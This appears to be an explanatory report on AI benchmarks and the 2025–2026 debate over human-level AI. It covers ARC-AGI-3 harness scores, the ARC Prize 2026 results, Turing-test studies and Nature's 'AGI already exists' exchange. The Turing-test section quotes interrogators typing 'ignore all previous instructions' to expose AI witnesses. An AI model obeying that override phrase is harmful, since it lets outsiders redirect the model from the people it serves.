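The total is 3.03, and dividing by 15 gives a game score of 20.2%. The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels solved, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The overall result is the average score across all games.

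Under this formula, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Even so, an AI that solved only the first level of every game at human speed would score 6.7%. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored far less than that on the hidden games, at 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1% respectively.

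Not all the people did well either. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Which score counts?

A model needs a harness to play these games. This is the software that shows it the screen, stores its history and sends its moves to the game. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI investigated and published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

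The harness had deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction, which summarises old material rather than deleting it. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

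The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison was probably unfair because OpenAI's figure came from the public games, while ARC Prize takes its official scores from hidden games, which are harder. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

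ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model both ways on the hidden games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The whole test cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 with the standard harness. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness, while the score with the adapter stayed above 98% at every setting from medium upwards.

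The technical report had argued for keeping the harness simple, because people who know the games can build their own insights into the software, and the score then partly measures those people. As evidence, it cited a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also wanted every model to face the same conditions, and argued that a future AGI would not need outside help tailored to a task.

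OpenAI answered that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that customers use them that way. Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he responded to OpenAI's results by saying that harnesses designed for the benchmark were off limits but that general settings "available to all API users" were fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and costs.

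Chollet's distinction is a good one, and it supports using the 99.9% as a measure of what GPT-6 Astra can do. The adapter contains no advice about the games. It lets the model keep a memory of its own thinking, as every human tester could. The 62.7% measures how well the model performs when it can keep only written notes. That is useful for comparing models, but the same conditions do not suit every model equally well. One disadvantage of the adapter is that outside researchers cannot read the reasoning it carries from one turn to the next.

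Neither score shows how much OpenAI had prepared its model for this type of game. The foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, so memorising the public games would not produce a score of 99.9%. Training on many invented games might still have helped.

### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Four teams passed the 85% grand-prize threshold on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, a figure that EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody claimed that test's $700,000 grand prize.

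Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit on the contest machines. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write and test programs that turn the input grids into the outputs, and another copy reviews their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the model tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. The system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 one. The files serve a similar purpose to OpenAI's adapter, but Frieder built the system for the contest, so its scores are weaker evidence of how the underlying model would handle an unrelated task.

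Faisal also gave the latest scores for commercial models on ARC-AGI-3, which depend heavily on the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Another result from the contest supports Rein's doubt about what the puzzles measure. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model overall, had a similar score a year earlier. A system can evidently do fairly well on these puzzles without being good at much else.

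The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test invention, with tasks that require a new idea and not just the use of known ones. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before an AI came close to solving it, ARC-AGI-2 less than two years, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months.

Chollet had suggested in the o3 report that AGI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3's tasks fit that description in March 2026 but no longer did by September, at least for a model that could keep its reasoning. If ordinary people also find ARC-AGI-4's tasks hard, a low score for AI would not be evidence, by Chollet's standard, that AGI had yet to arrive.

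### A last exam and a first exam

Unlike ARC, Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that are hard for nearly everyone. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to ancient languages, and Nature published the research paper in January 2026. The leading models scored below 10% when the exam first appeared online a year earlier, partly because the organisers had kept only questions that leading models got wrong. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5%. A high score would be evidence of expert knowledge, but it would not answer Chollet's question, because ordinary people would fail the exam.

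*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), published in November, addressed that question more directly. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and each is based on a question that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested scored 96% to 98% with one try at each question. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly on every try and on slightly different versions of the question.

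The drop is less serious than it sounds, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes random mistakes will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. But the lower figure is more useful to someone who relies on a model to do the same simple job every day, and it measures the problem Pavlick raised in 2023, when she objected to systems that are usually right and occasionally bizarre. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. By the end of 2026, tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI had become difficult to find, and many of the remaining ones involved vision.

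## The argument over human-level intelligence, 2025 to 2026

While ARC Prize was building harder puzzles, cognitive scientists in San Diego kept running the Turing test, and in 2025 machines began to pass a strict version of it. In February 2026, four academics argued in Nature that AGI already existed. Their critics mostly accepted the test results but disputed whether such behaviour is enough to count as AGI.

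### A stricter Turing test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) came closer to Turing's original game than they had in 2023, when their interrogators judged one partner at a time. In the new study, each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine simultaneously, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to say which was the person. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. The results first appeared in March 2025. The version published in the journal PNAS in May 2026 adds an experiment with 15-minute conversations.

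Every language model received a prompt with recent news, details of the game and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, in per cent.

| Machine | All 5-minute games | Students | Online recruits | 15-minute games (online) |
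|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73 | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 56 | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38 | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36 | 28 | 42 | – |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21 | 17 | 25 | – |

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in the longer games because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not simply guessing, which would also have produced scores near 50%.

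The evidence for passing the Turing test is strong for GPT-4.5 and weaker for Llama. Among students, Llama with its persona won 49 of 108 games. A sample that size is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%, so failing to detect a difference from 50% doesn't establish that there is none. The GPT-4.5 result has an odder problem. Judges took it for the human 73% of the time, but if they couldn't tell it apart from a person, the expected rate would be about 50%. Somebody who knew about the pattern could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that real people would also differ in how human they seemed to a stranger, so a machine can seem more human than most of them.

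The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. The model's knowledge and reasoning were the same in both conditions, so the extra 37 points must have come from its manner. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the pass. They argue that any program needs instructions, and that a developer could train the persona into the model. They also argue that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This last argument seems to overrate the machine, because the human witnesses weren't coached to seem human. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

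The team had also found a good persona by trying five prompts and seven models. Without it, GPT-4.5 had the goal and a lot of information about the setting but could not infer how to behave, which is a real limitation, although adding a few lines of text removed it.

The interrogators rarely asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Their verdicts were most accurate when they said something bizarre, typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", or noticed that a witness didn't know something, which suggested the witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to seeming human.

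A much larger study, which Nature Human Behaviour published in October 2026, supports that reading. Its 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning an image, giving the first word a cue brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The other three were vision tasks, which the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes as naming the dominant colour of a scene, naming three objects in it, and predicting where a person would look. In 72,191 trials, judges saw one answer at a time and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

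In the conversation task, human judges recognised people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, an average of 56.5%. The average was the same for captions and 52.5% for word associations. The judges could read but not ask questions, which made the trials easier for the machines than a real Turing test. Many of the machines were old, including one of the better imitators, Blenderbot, a chatbot that predates ChatGPT. When two AI systems talked to each other, judges took Blenderbot for human 67% of the time, while they recognised conversations between two humans as human 64% of the time.

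Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a model imitated people and how well it did on conventional measures of performance. If imitation were a good measure of intelligence, the two should rise together. They also trained simple programs as judges, which did far better than people, so the machines' answers still differed from human ones in ways that most human judges missed. The 33 AI experts in the study were better than other people at spotting the machines, whereas Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing about LLMs.

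### Does the test need a replacement?

In October 2025, Elizabeth Gibney reported for Nature on a meeting at the Royal Society in London, 75 years after Turing's paper. Most researchers there thought the test had outlived its purpose. Wolsky's *AI language models killed the Turing test* reports that they wanted to ask what AI can do safely and usefully instead of whether it can mimic people. Gibney quoted one researcher as saying, "Let's figure out the kind of AI we want, and test for those things", a quotation that also appears in Briefly's *AI language models killed the Turing test*. Another thought AGI might not be the right goal, "at least not now".

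That is sensible advice for someone deciding what to build, but it doesn't settle whether existing systems are intelligent. People might want to know that even about systems they wish had not been built.

Other speakers objected to the judges. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who opened the meeting, thought Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings", Communications of the ACM reported. The magazine also credited Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, with warning that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had used those words about his own program in the 1970s. ELIZA's 23% in San Diego suggests the worry is partly right, though some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

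Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, has wanted a harder test since 2014. In his "comprehension challenge", a machine would watch a television programme and answer questions about it. He wrote in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that he would be impressed by a model that followed four seasons of *Succession* and explained who was lying to whom, and why. Nobody had fully built the challenge. The questions would have to be new each time, because viewers publish analyses within hours of a broadcast, and people might have to mark the answers by hand. The journal Science has also published a proposal for "next Turing tests".

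Turing also had defenders. *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025), a blog reply to Gibney's article, argued that the speakers were discarding Turing's idea of asking a testable question along with the test. Rapaport (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, accepted that LLMs may not be intelligent, but argued that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people consider an LLM intelligent.

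This defence explains how people will treat machines better than it settles what the machines are. The San Diego scores depended on a persona, and telling a system to use slang should not make it intelligent. But Turing's idea does not require five minutes of small talk with an untrained judge. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting hours, with expert interrogators and rewards for accuracy, and nobody can dismiss the results before running those tests.

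### The claim that AGI already exists

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in Nature in February 2026. Their subheading was "The evidence is clear". The article is a Comment, so the conclusion belongs to its four authors and not to the journal, although Nature did invite it, as Erika Johnson wrote for UC San Diego. The authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test study. That is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the same university.)

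They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and explain this as sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains, not just engaging with them superficially. They give no exact threshold for "sufficient" and rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

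The definition leaves out several things that people often demand of AGI. An AGI system doesn't have to be perfect or know everything, since no human meets either standard. It also doesn't have to work like a human mind or exceed one. Chen told Johnson that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

The evidence has three levels. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. The authors claimed only the first two levels for the models of the time, and argued that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any human meets it.

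Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what one observes. We conclude that other people are intelligent because that best explains what they say and do, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. Chen and colleagues ask for the same standard for machines, and point out that we often credit people with intelligence on much weaker evidence.

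The Comment then answers ten objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes four of the answers along with philosophers' reactions, and those four give a fair idea of the argument.

One criticism is that models make things up. The authors reply that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected that a model's errors can be quite unlike human ones. Another commenter added that a professor can usually tell you where their knowledge runs out, while a model's mistakes are hard to predict. The commenter's objection is more serious, because knowing the limits of your knowledge matters in nearly every domain. This ability is also a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it.

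**Models need far more data than children do.** The authors respond by comparing two chess masters who now play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. This answers the objection only if one has already defined intelligence by what a system can do, rather than by how efficiently it learns, as Chollet does.

**Models have no body.** Most people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, another commenter, replied that Hawking did have a body, and that the objection is about learning from how the environment responds to one's actions. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a tension with the definition, because it is odd to base the standard on human tasks and then call it human-centred when some of those tasks involve movement.

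One objection is that models have no goals of their own. The authors respond by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while speaking only when someone asked it a question. Conner thought this argument far too quick, because forming new goals in new situations might be part of what makes intelligence general. The Oracle shows that something could be very knowledgeable without initiative, but the dispute is over whether it would be generally intelligent.

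Some responses were hostile, but Martin Peterson, also a philosopher, found the article convincing. He reminded the others that it was a comment, not a research paper, which excuses some of its brevity.

### Is behaviour enough?

The most developed objection on Daily Nous came from Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics. He argues that an enormous look-up table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that intelligence can't consist in good output. Maudlin accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says the inference has to use everything we know, including how the thing came about. For example, a glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocer's shop, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit.

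The look-up table refutes the idea that intelligence is only behaviour. It is less useful against the argument that intelligence is the best explanation for the behaviour, because no such table could exist. Jones and Bergen's messages could be 300 characters long. At roughly one bit per character, a common estimate for English, there are about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sensible messages of that length, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants that the table is impossibly large and says his point is conceptual. But a system small enough to build must produce its replies some other way, and the question is whether that way deserves to be called intelligence.

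Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, thinks the question of human-level intelligence is already settled. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the only explanation available for what people do, because we have no complete account of how human minds work. But we know that LLMs work by statistically predicting text, and in Vannacci's view this explains their behaviour without any mention of understanding.

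This argument implies that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists explained the brain completely. "Prediction" also describes what developers train a model to do, but not much of what the model learns in order to do it, such as the Othello model's internal board. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged, which is hard to reconcile with Vannacci's claim that the explanation is already sufficient.

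Edward Feser, a philosopher in the Aristotelian tradition, attacked the definition in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He argued that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if cognitive tasks are those that need intelligence. He also argued that the definition is too broad, because a good simulation would satisfy it, just as pyrite would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellow metal. He thinks we know that AI is only a simulation because it manipulates symbols without any access to their meaning, and he compared it to stage magic, whose methods can't produce real magic.

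The complaint about circularity is fair, though the list of domains gives "cognitive" some content. The comparison with magic is weaker, because a magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, whereas a machine's valid proof really is valid. Feser needs a further argument that the machine lacks something even when its proof is valid. He argues that no computer can grasp meaning, which Chen and colleagues deny. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the disagreement to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism will not find the Comment persuasive, whatever further tests show.

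### Objections that tests can address

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made a more empirical case, first in a short letter to Nature and then in a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI, which they say used to mean robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. High scores don't establish that competence, they argue, because developers can train for the tests.

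Their best evidence comes from an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources. Models often gave the same ratings as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident verdict even if the uncertainty was stated in the input. Chen and colleagues don't require a human-like mind, so the different criteria would not trouble them, but the overconfidence should, because it is a flaw in the judgement itself and shows up in behaviour.

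Other parts of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' case are weaker. They cite small economic gains from AI and the few firms that report meaningful returns, but returns also depend on prices, regulation and how quickly companies reorganise, and an intelligent person can be unprofitable to employ. They also said that current systems generalise poorly to new situations. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores, a month after the Comment, seemed to support them and suggest that the Comment was premature. By September, however, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score when it could keep its reasoning, so the objection no longer held for at least that kind of novelty.

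Some of the argument is about terminology. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticizes the Comment for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with many additional associations. A reader could accept that LLMs have general abilities in the Comment's sense and still deny that they are what AI companies have promised as AGI.

### Measuring abilities separately

A research paper in Nature in April 2026 set out to measure the demands of each task and the abilities of each model on the same scales, rather than answer the yes-or-no question about human-level intelligence. The preprint is titled *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

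The method starts with 18 rubrics, which cover abilities such as reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features that make a task harder for other reasons. An LLM uses them to rate each question's demands, typically from 0 to 5. A question might need level 4 reasoning but only level 1 knowledge of science. The researchers then measure how a model's success rate falls as the demand for an ability rises. The model's level on that ability is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Finally, they train a predictor on the demand ratings and the model's past results to estimate whether the model will succeed on a new question.

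An invented curve shows what this means in practice. Suppose reasoning is the only demand that matters, and a model's chance of success is:

```
chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (ability − demand)))
```

A model with a reasoning ability of 3 would solve 82% of questions at level 2, half of those at level 3 and 18% of those at level 4. If one team tested it at level 2 and another at level 4, the first could report that it reasons well and the second that it can't reason, even though both had measured it correctly.

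The method accounts for much of the disagreement about whether AI can reason by showing that tests described as measuring reasoning differ in difficulty, and that many measure other things as well. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* gives the example of a civil service examination that is supposed to test logic but also requires specialised knowledge. Another benchmark, on reasoning about time, has only questions of medium difficulty, so it can't separate models well above that level from each other, or models well below it.

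Microsoft reported that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and more accurate than existing methods. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if a model solves 80% of the questions, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. Predicting results on kinds of task the predictor has never seen is harder, and that is also where a user would most want help.

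Profiles of this kind would make the argument over Chen and colleagues' Comment more definite, because "sufficient breadth and depth" could be defined as a minimum level on each scale. People would still have to choose the minimum. And because the profiles are based entirely on right and wrong answers, a critic such as Maudlin or Feser could accept every number in them without conceding that the model is intelligent.
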